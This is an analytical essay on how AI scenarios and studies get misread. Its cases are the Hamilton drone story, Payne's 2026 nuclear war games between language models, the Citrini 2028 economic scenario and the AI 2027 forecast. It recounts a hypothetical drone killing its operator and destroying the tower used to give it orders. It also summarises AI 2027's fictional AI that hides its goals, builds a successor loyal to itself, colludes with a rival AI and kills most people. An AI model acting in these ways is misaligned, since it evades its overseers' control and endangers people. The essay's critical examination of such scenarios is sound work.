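Ministers usually hear about a scenario or a study through a briefing or a headline, which can leave out its conditions. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI testing for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its human operator because orders to hold fire stopped it from scoring. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give orders.

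The society included the story in an online summary of the conference. Within days, news outlets around the world reported that an AI drone had killed its operator in a simulated test, and some headlines left out "simulated". The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

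The story is a fair illustration of how a badly chosen reward can go wrong, but whoever made it up decided what the drone did, so it is almost no evidence of how a real drone would behave. Hamilton's correction should have returned people to whatever they believed before they heard the story, so anyone who ended up less worried about military AI than they were at the start also made a mistake.

### A nuclear crisis with three AI players

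*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), published in February 2026 by a strategy professor at King's College London, reports on games that AI models actually played. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash acted as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning as they played.

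On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 options, which Payne adapted from one by Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, one was a return to the positions before the crisis, and eleven were kinds of diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The other ten were nuclear. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the values that Payne used for scoring:

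| Value | Nuclear option |
|---|---|
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 175 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| 250 | Set off a demonstration explosion |
| 350 | Threaten the opponent's forces |
| 450 | Make a tactical strike on a military target |
| 575 | Strike a military base in the opponent's homeland |
| 725 | Make several tactical strikes |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
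| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike and give a last warning |
| 1000 | Attack the capital and population centres |

The side that chose the action higher on the escalation ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but neither side lost points for civilian deaths. A threat to bomb cities gained relatively little territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The rules therefore favoured escalation and, near the top of the ladder, nuclear use.

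The stories that Payne gave the models also pushed them toward escalation. One included the line "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". Another mentioned the taboo on nuclear weapons but added that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation.

But the rules and stories did not determine everything, whereas in Millennium Challenge they largely did. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. GPT-5.2 played four of these against other models and lost them all, because it held back while they escalated. The other twelve games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 played eight of these and won six. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 without deadlines to 900 with them.

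Payne calls this a natural experiment, but the games with deadlines also had different stories from those without. The games about an imminent first strike and the overthrow of the government all had deadlines, while those about alliances and rising powers had none. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Playing the same story with and without a deadline would separate them.

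### What "95%" counts

Payne found tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the exception, GPT-5.2 played against itself for all 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

This count includes any game in which either side took at least one action worth 450 or more. The 21 games had 329 turns and 658 actions, two per turn. Payne lists 28 actions worth 450 or more that were followed by another turn. That list leaves out the games' 42 final actions, so between 28 and 70 of the 658 actions reached that level.

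| What one counts | At 450 or above |
|---|---|
| Games in which either side did it at least once | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Players who did it at least once in a game | 32 of 42 (76%) |
| Individual actions | 28 to 70 of 658 (4–11%) |

These figures are compatible because a long game gives a rare action many chances to occur. The average game had about 31 actions. If each of them had a 7% chance of being at that level, the chance of at least one in a game would be:

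1 − 0.93³¹ ≈ 0.89

The 95% figure is better for judging whether a crisis would stay non-nuclear, since one bomb would end a taboo that has held since 1945. It does not mean that the models chose nuclear weapons 95% of the time.

The word "use" is also slightly too strong. A threat to bomb cities (850) and a last warning (950) both count as "450 or above", though neither involves firing anything. Payne mentions three strategic threats that lacked the full consequences of nuclear war, apparently because nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. If nobody used one later in those games either, fewer than 20 games involved nuclear use. Because 21 games is a small sample, the rate in a much longer series of similar games could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 99%.

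### Accidents that only went upwards

To imitate the confusion of war, Payne gave every action from 125 upwards a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of going wrong, depending on the model's own assessment of the risk of miscalculation. An accident always raised the action by one to three rungs, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times in the games, and two were accidents. In one, GPT-5.2 chose the last warning, at 950 on the escalation ladder, and the accident rule raised its choice by one rung. In the other, it chose several tactical strikes, at 725, and the rule raised its choice by three rungs. Only Gemini chose an all-out attack, on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions included the sentence "Success requires decisive nuclear action".

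Real accidents can make a crisis worse, so adding such accidents to a game is a reasonable way to study how players respond to them. But real accidents can also prevent escalation, as when an order to fire never arrives. A rule that allows accidents only to escalate the crisis will raise any measure of how far the games escalated.

Payne explains this several times, but the distinction slips elsewhere in his paper. Some footnotes state that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war. He also suggests that Claude had learned never to start one, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini had both "proved willing to reach 1000". GPT-5.2 had not chosen to go that far, and Claude may have been lucky. It reached exactly 850, two rungs below all-out war, ten times. Suppose each of those actions had a 10% chance of an accident, and jumps of one, two and three rungs were equally likely. The chance that at least one would have become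 an all-out attack is:

1 − (1 − 0.1 × ⅔)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5

With slightly worse luck, Claude would have had an all-out war on its record without making a single different decision.

### From the paper to the headlines

Payne (2026) called nuclear use "near-universal" in *Shall we play a game?*, a short account for the university's website. He included the accidents, writing that all-out bombing happened "a couple of times by accident, just once as a deliberate choice".

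In its press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), King's College London reported that GPT-5.2 "climbed to the highest nuclear thresholds" under deadlines but did not mention the accident rule. The release also uses 95% for two different findings, which a journalist in a hurry could easily confuse. The headline is about signalling, meaning nuclear threats and preparations, while a later quotation from Payne is about the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Both figures are in the paper, where both sides signalled in 95% of games and at least one side used tactical weapons in 95%.

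The news coverage changed the finding further. Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* makes a share of games sound like a share of decisions. TechSpot wrote that in 86% of the simulations the models "chose actions that exceeded what their own reasoning described as appropriate", but 86% is the share of games with accidents, in which the simulation had overridden the models' choices.

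The study also appears in a database of AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments. The entry, OECD's *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026), has a summary written by AI. Its title is roughly right if "nuclear war" means any nuclear strike. A reader who takes it to mean the destruction of cities will be badly wrong, because that happened in at most three of the 21 games. A note on the page says that its contents are not the official views of the OECD, but anyone who cites the entry can leave that out too.

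Some articles included caveats in the text but opened or closed with alarming language. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne's remark that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but ends with "AI likes nukes (for now). Prepare accordingly." Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* quotes him making a similar point, then calls the results unsettling.

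Other writers made the study look more reassuring than it was. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reported tactical nuclear use in about 75% of games and said no model had voluntarily chosen all-out war, although Gemini had. The newsletter post *AI Hype Goes Nucular* attacked a *Newsweek* headline about AI choosing the "nuclear option" and dismissed the underlying study of 21 games as pseudoscience, although the headline's flaws were a poor reason to reject the study.

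The coverage appeared during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude. A little-known newsletter post, *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, notes that the university publicised the study on 24 February, the day the defence secretary gave Anthropic an ultimatum. The dates alone don't show that the study influenced anyone in the dispute, which was already weeks old. The study's obvious lesson for a defence ministry is caution, whereas the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its use of AI. The post also wrongly says that Claude's perfect record without deadlines covered three games, when the paper lists six.

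### What the games are evidence about

The most thorough reply came from two specialists in war games, Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*. They praise the design of Payne's study and say he was more careful than most of the headlines. But they object to commentators taking the study as proof that AI will make nuclear crises more dangerous, or as a sign that AI players could replace people in war games. They argue that war games exist to study human judgement under pressure, so a game between language models provides data about language models.

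Panda and Reddie think the models' escalation was predictable. Language models learn from published writing about nuclear strategy, most of which concerns threats, resolve and deterrence. Much less of it covers how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on their threats being believed, and they discuss their doubts in private. Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible explanation and admit that nobody can be sure how training text affects a model's output.

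Panda and Reddie are right that the games are weak evidence of what a president would do, but their explanation for the escalation does not make it harmless. If a general asks a model for advice, whether it leans towards escalation matters much more than whether it learned to do so from Kahn's books. Axios reports that the US military used Claude in its January 2026 raid to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. That is very different from launching missiles, but Payne is mainly concerned with AI that advises human strategists.

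One of Payne's results holds despite all the objections to the headlines. Losing models sometimes became less violent, but in about 650 actions, no model chose any of the eight concessions, not even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the positions before the crisis, which happened 45 times.

An adviser like that would be dangerous in a real crisis. In 1962 the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis by withdrawing its missiles, and the United States privately agreed to remove some of its own from Turkey. Neither side could have done this if its only options had been different levels of force.

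The result may still reflect Payne's scenarios as much as the models. In all seven, losing or backing down had terrible consequences, such as the defection of allies, the end of the regime or "certain destruction". A fair test would include a crisis in which a small concession would do little harm. If the models still made no concessions, that would be much stronger evidence about the models themselves.

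Payne also had no human players, so his games cannot show that AI is more aggressive than people. For that claim, he cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. They found the models significantly more aggressive and highly sensitive to how a scenario was framed. That sensitivity is another reason to vary Payne's stories.

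Some later experiments vary such conditions more carefully. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) fixes nine rounds of a worsening crisis in advance, asks a model to decide only the tenth, and changes only the language of the prompt. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) includes a test of whether describing a threat as existential changes a model's choices. Seven months after Payne's paper, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game between nuclear-armed AI players in a border dispute, and answered "We Don't Know" to the question in their title, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*

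### A memo from June 2028

People may not treat a scenario as hypothetical even when it is clearly labelled at the top. On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published an essay called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Its preface, which appears in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, includes the words "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction". The rest is written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on an economic collapse.

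Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, summarises the chain of events:

1. Companies replace white-collar workers with AI agents.
2. The workers stop spending, and businesses that sell to consumers shrink.
3. Borrowers default on private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks.
4. The losses spread to insurance companies that hold the loans.

The essay calls the cycle of lost jobs and lost spending a feedback loop with "no natural brake". In its scenario, according to Fortune (2026), unemployment is 10.2% by June 2028 and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38%. Figures this exact look like measurements, but they are hypothetical. The essay repeats its caveat at the end, where, according to Askwho, who made an audio version, it returns to February 2026 and treats the crisis as a risk to prepare for.

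About 16 million people read the scenario on the social network X. On the Monday after publication, IBM's shares fell by nearly 13% and those of KKR, an investment firm, by 9%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the reaction to Orson Welles's 1938 radio drama about a Martian invasion, which he says caused thousands of Americans to panic.

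The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic of 1938. Krugman's comparison may therefore fit in a way he did not intend, because the story of the Citrini crash, which is also about people mistaking fiction for fact, could be exaggerated too.

### How much of the fall the essay explains

Traders had other news to consider that Monday. President Trump had just announced new global tariffs after the Supreme Court struck down many of his earlier ones. IBM's shareholders also had a more direct reason to sell than an essay about 2028, because Anthropic published a post that day about using Claude to modernise programs in COBOL, an old programming language that many organisations still use on IBM mainframes.

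KKR's fall fits the essay better because the firm has a large private-credit business, and in the essay's scenario job losses lead to financial losses in private credit. Investors had been worrying about private credit for months, though, so the essay may have added to an existing fear. The essay probably explains some of KKR's fall, little of IBM's and a modest part of the market's. A more exact estimate would require comparing companies whose business was threatened in the scenario with similar companies whose business was not, after allowing for the tariffs.

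Even the part that the essay caused need not have been panic. If investors become more worried about a crash, share prices should fall by roughly:

fall in price = rise in the crash's probability × size of the crash

If the crash would take 38% off the index, a 1% fall implies that investors raised their probability of a crash by about 2.6 percentage points. A sensible investor could change their mind by that much after reading a good argument they had not considered. KKR's 9% fall is harder to justify. If the crisis would halve KKR's value, and the essay's story caused the whole fall, investors raised the probability by 18 points.

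James Van Geelen, who runs Citrini Research, wrote the essay with Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. Anyone who had bet against the shares the essay affected would have profited when they fell. Such an interest would be a reason to check the essay rather than reject it, as it is with AI companies' warnings.

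Fortune reported that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, "systematically debunks" the scenario. The firm's report, by Frank Flight, used current economic data. Citadel Securities trades shares, so it has its own interests in what investors believe. Current data can show that a collapse has not begun, which is useful to know when markets are falling, but it can't debunk a scenario about 2028 whose writers never claimed that the collapse was under way.

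Linas's objection to the scenario's speed is better. He calculates that the economy would have to change 10 to 12 times as fast as it ever has, while every force that normally counteracts a slump failed at once. Interest rate cuts and government support for people who lose their jobs, for example, would both have to be too weak or too late. That makes this route to a crisis unlikely, though AI could still cause serious unemployment more slowly or without a financial crash.

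Events since February also count against the fast version. Todd's review in October 2026, eight months into the 28-month scenario, found no large effect on employment or economic output. A spiral in which job losses cause more job losses could still start late, but it would have to run even faster to reach 10.2% unemployment by June 2028.

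## Using a missed date to dismiss the danger

On 3 April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI takes over AI research and by the end of 2027 is far more capable than any human. That August, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomer narratives" had been wrong, although the story's most frightening events were set about a year and a half later.

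### How the authors wrote AI 2027

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In 2021 he had written a similar essay about the years up to 2026. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) says the essay got many things wrong but foresaw, more than a year before ChatGPT, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an excellent record, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

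They wrote the story a few months at a time, asking at each point what would probably happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. In any long story, each step can seem likely while the whole sequence is unlikely. Lifland acknowledged this in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the scenario. He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out the details gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if a particular one is unlikely.

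The main steps concern a fictional American company called OpenBrain:

1. In 2025 AI agents appear that are impressive but unreliable.
2. In early 2026 OpenBrain uses AI to improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without it.
3. In February 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model. In March the company has a new one that programs better than any human, and runs huge numbers of copies.
4. By September 2027 its AI does research better than any human, and each model helps to build a more capable successor. The newest one has goals of its own, which it hides.
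5. In October somebody leaks a memo about the evidence that it is hiding them, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because China is close behind. The AI designs a successor loyal to itself, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart and in 2030 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company isolates the model, brings in outside researchers and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in charge, but only a very small group of them. The slowdown ending was written second, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. *AI 2027* says this ending is not a recommended plan, and *AI 2040* was the same team's later attempt to provide one.

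When AI 2027 was published in April 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but most of them thought it would probably come later. These views are compatible because a forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, and still think it 80% likely that AGI will arrive in some other year. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he put the chance at 50%, was close to the scenario's date for AGI when he began writing, but had moved to 2028 by publication. Lifland's was later still. So the title named a year by which even the lead author thought AGI would probably not have arrived. The supplements on the website gave wide ranges, but far more people read a title than a supplement. In November 2025, the authors added a note to the top of the site explaining the difference between the most likely year and the median, which would have been more useful at publication.

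Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. A week earlier, Douthat (2025) had interviewed Kokotajlo for *The New York Times* in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. The transcript appeared under the words "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination."

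### The argument about the model

The dates were based on a model of when AI would program better than the best humans. One version started from the time horizon, which the research group METR developed to measure the length of task an AI can complete with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The horizon had been doubling every few months. In one of the model's curves, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

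A physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of this in June 2025. The trouble with the curve is easiest to see by adding up the doublings. If the first takes *T* months, then all of them together take:

*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = *T* ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10*T*

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the forecast has AI doing tasks of any length within 45 months, almost regardless of how capable AI is today. An AI that could only manage tasks lasting a fraction of a second would get there at the same time as one that could already work for an hour. The date therefore comes from the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last, and titotal thought the forecast gave little reason for that assumption.

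Lifland acknowledged and corrected several of the mistakes that titotal found, but he defended the shape of the curve. A person who can do a job that lasts a month can usually do one that lasts a year, so an AI that fully matched people would have no limit on the length of its tasks, and any curve that gets there has to steepen. That's a good argument for steepening at some point, but it doesn't establish when the steepening begins or why it should be 10%. By August 2026 Lifland and his co-authors had largely come to agree. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses", including that people strongly disagree about how far the trend should steepen and get vastly different dates as a result.

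Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) admit in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they had also shared a graph whose curve didn't match their own model. The error later made progress look slower relative to the scenario. By the end of 2025, time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's speed, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph.

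A broader complaint was that *AI 2027* presented fiction as research. Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *The New York Times* that the forecast did not seem to rest on scientific evidence. Its authors replied that they had labelled it a scenario, had published their reasoning so that anyone could criticise it, and would pay prizes for good alternative scenarios. Titotal could find the model's faults only because its authors had published it, which counts in their favour. But the complaint has some force against the presentation, because decimal points and supporting papers can make readers think the dates were calculated, when much of the work was judgement.

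### "Postponed"

Sacks wrote his post two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. He argued that the leading models were close in performance, whereas in the doom stories one company's model improves itself and leaves the rest behind. Sriram Krishnan, who also advised the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". In July 2026, as he was leaving the job, Krishnan said the administration would not require formal licensing for AI, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

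In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected AGI around 2030. A new version of the authors' model at the end of December also gave later dates. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about AI, announced that the scenario had been postponed. On 27 January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post about how its forecasts had changed, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings".

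Then the dates moved back again. These are Kokotajlo's own forecasts, though the milestones differ:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | 50% likely by |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| December 2025 | A company would rather lose its programmers than its AI programming tools | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | A company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI researchers | end of 2028 |
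| November 2026 | The same | during 2027 |

Someone who keeps postponing a predicted doomsday can't be proved wrong, so revisions deserve suspicion. Readers can judge them better by knowing what prompted them and whether they always go in the same direction. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give four reasons for the change in April. METR had improved its measurements, there were results for three new models, the authors had cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to about four, and Kokotajlo had lowered the time horizon he thought AI would need from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. Anyone can check the first three reasons, but the fourth is one man's impression, and a forecaster who wanted a nearer date could always claim to be impressed by a model.

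### The date, the mechanism and the danger

"AI 2027 was wrong" can mean that its date was wrong, that the process it describes doesn't happen, or that advanced AI isn't dangerous. People switch between these claims without noticing, but each claim needs different evidence.

For the date, one has to wait for it to pass, or show that the steps leading up to it are running late. Even then the effect on a sensible reader may be small. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance of superhuman AI by the end of 2027, a 50% chance that it comes between 2028 and 2035, and a 30% chance that it comes later or never. Her total for 2035 is 70%. If 2027 passes without it, her new estimate is:

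50% ÷ (100% − 20%) = 62.5%

When a scenario's date passes without the predicted event, a reader should be a little less worried about the next decade. The missed date should reassure her completely only if she had put nearly all her probability on that one year. In August 2025 the date in *AI 2027* had not yet passed, so she had no reason for even that small change, except whatever she could learn from the pace of AI progress so far. The only flat prediction in the paper's opening lines is that superhuman AI will have an enormous effect "over the next decade", which runs until 2035.

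In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. Evidence about this mechanism has to come from inside the companies. It includes how fast their models are improving, how much of that is due to AI, and whether anything, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, stops the cycle. Sacks's remark about models bunching together at least addressed this mechanism. But OpenBrain doesn't pull far ahead in the scenario until 2027, so readers should have expected close competition in 2025.

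Anyone claiming that the danger is absent would have to show that very capable AI systems will do what people want, or that people could stop them if they didn't. A missed date has almost no bearing on either question. A failed mechanism has some bearing, because slower progress leaves more time to find and fix problems, but an AI that took twenty years to build could still have goals nobody intended. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an explosion in AI's abilities produces systems more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Despite disagreeing about timing, they agreed that either probability is high enough for civilisation to need a plan.

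The same separation applies to anyone who uses the scenario to alarm people. If AI does begin to outdo human researchers in September 2027, the scenario's date and mechanism will have held up well, but whether such an AI wants to kill anyone will still be an open question.

### What had happened by December 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in February 2026. They gave each measurable prediction a multiplier, in which 1 means that the world was moving at the scenario's pace and 0.5 that it was moving half as fast. Overall they got about 0.65. Averaging over single predictions instead of categories gives 0.75, but they thought this less informative. The results varied a lot:

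- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was 74.5% in mid-2025. The scenario had it rising from 72% to 85%.
- OpenAI's revenue reached a yearly rate of about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- The scenario had a leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI got there in October.
- AI was speeding up programmers less than predicted, mainly because the authors had overestimated how much it was doing so in early 2025.

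The scenario's leap from automated programming to superintelligence takes up the whole of 2027, which began 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the pace:

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or about the end of 2027

33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or about the middle of 2029

Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. On this evidence, the scenario was late by only a year or two. In July 2026 they raised the overall figure to about 0.75.

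The AI 2027 team graded its own predictions. *AI 2027 Tracker*, a website whose creator has no connection with the team, also follows the predictions and gives evidence for and against each. But it uses the team's grades as one of its reference points, so agreement between the two isn't entirely independent confirmation.

The most important evidence came out on 5 November, after METR had spent 11 weeks looking at internal data from Anthropic and interviewing about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on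 the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

A speed-up of a tenth would have very different implications for the scenario than a speed-up of nearly three times, and outsiders can do little to narrow the range. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. That judgement is easier to trust because METR doesn't seem to have been looking for this answer. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

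In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. That is five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now think AI will probably surpass human researchers during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows it down.

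So the model behind the scenario failed too, in the opposite direction from the one its critics complained about. A reader who relaxed when the scenario was "postponed" would have been relying on a forecast that its makers abandoned within a year. It would be just as rash to treat the November dates as settled, because they rest mainly on one estimate, for one company, with a wide range.

| Step in *AI 2027* | Position in December 2026 |
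|---|---|
| Impressive but unreliable agents, 2025 | Happened |
| AI speeds up a leading company's research by half, early 2026 | Behind schedule in February; ahead by November, if METR is right |
| AI surpasses the best programmers, March 2027 | Not yet due |
| AI surpasses human researchers, September 2027 | Not yet due; the authors again expect it in 2027 |
| AI hides its goals and a committee decides what to do, autumn 2027 | Not yet due |

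### How much acceleration there is

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI was contributing much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said it had now met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed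 in current models.

That statement is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it sounds, because a company can meet the threshold by forecasting. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. METR's review also shows why the mechanism and the danger have to be judged separately. METR agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may have been speeding up research dramatically.

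Cotra also works out how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power, so doubling the total means improving algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding those improvements takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

speed of research = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

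With the same number of chips, making the research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. One estimate raises this to about ten times, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff say AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to that estimate, though people tend to be poor judges of their own productivity.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the alarming charts are badly misleading. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own researchers use AI. By his figures, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while extrapolating from METR's benchmarks gives nearly 27 hours. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would suggest.

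It's hard to see how an AI that is reliable for only 12 minutes could make anyone ten times as productive. Naam considers the objections that Anthropic may be far ahead and that some of the tasks in OpenAI's data may have been impossible, even for a person. It's also possible that Anthropic's staff are exaggerating. Comparable data from Anthropic would do much to settle the question, and Naam is right to demand them.

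METR's update of 20 November contains evidence for both sides. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models were improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research. But the clearest gains were on tasks with answers that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. To surpass human researchers, as the AI does in *AI 2027*, models would need good ideas about what to try next as well as the ability to write the code. If that kind of judgement keeps lagging, the mechanism may work for programming and then stall.

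### Warnings that stop what they warn of

A missed date can also mean that people acted on the warning and prevented the harm. Many twentieth-century programs stored only the last two digits of the year. On 1 January 2000, such a program working out the age of someone born in 1965 would calculate 00 − 65 and get −65. Engineers warned that this could disrupt banks, power stations and hospitals. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

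The Y2K warning was self-defeating, in that it failed to come true because people acted on it. Engineers could show that the problem was real by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired machine and watching it fail. They also knew exactly how each repair prevented the failure. The quiet New Year alone does not show that the problem was real, since a hoax would have ended just as quietly. It is less clear that the danger was as large as the loudest warnings suggested. Italy and South Korea spent much less and also had few serious problems, although they could use repairs that others had paid for.

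The idea is easy to abuse, because it can excuse any failed forecast. If the disaster comes, the forecaster was right. If it doesn't, the forecaster saved everyone. But no observation can support a claim whichever way it turns out. Suppose a reader thinks it 50% likely that a danger is real, and that a real danger would cause a disaster this year with a probability of 40% if nobody acted. After a quiet year in which nobody did, her estimate should be:

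(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 37.5%

If people took precautions that would have cut the 40% to 4%, the same calculation with 0.96 in place of 0.6 gives about 49%, so the quiet year barely changes her estimate. Precautions can't raise it above the 50% she started with, so a forecaster who claims that the calm proves the warning right has gone too far. A company that cites a year without accidents as proof that its safeguards work makes the same mistake, but toward complacency. The year is evidence for the safeguards only if there would probably have been an accident without them.

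Anyone who offers the excuse that a warning changed the outcome should be able to name the action that made the difference. Some defenders of the climate scenario RCP8.5 credited warnings with moving the world off its path, though most baselines had been below it all along. *AI 2027* had no such excuse in late 2025, since the leading companies were still racing each other, and Kokotajlo didn't offer one. He said that progress had been slower than in the story.

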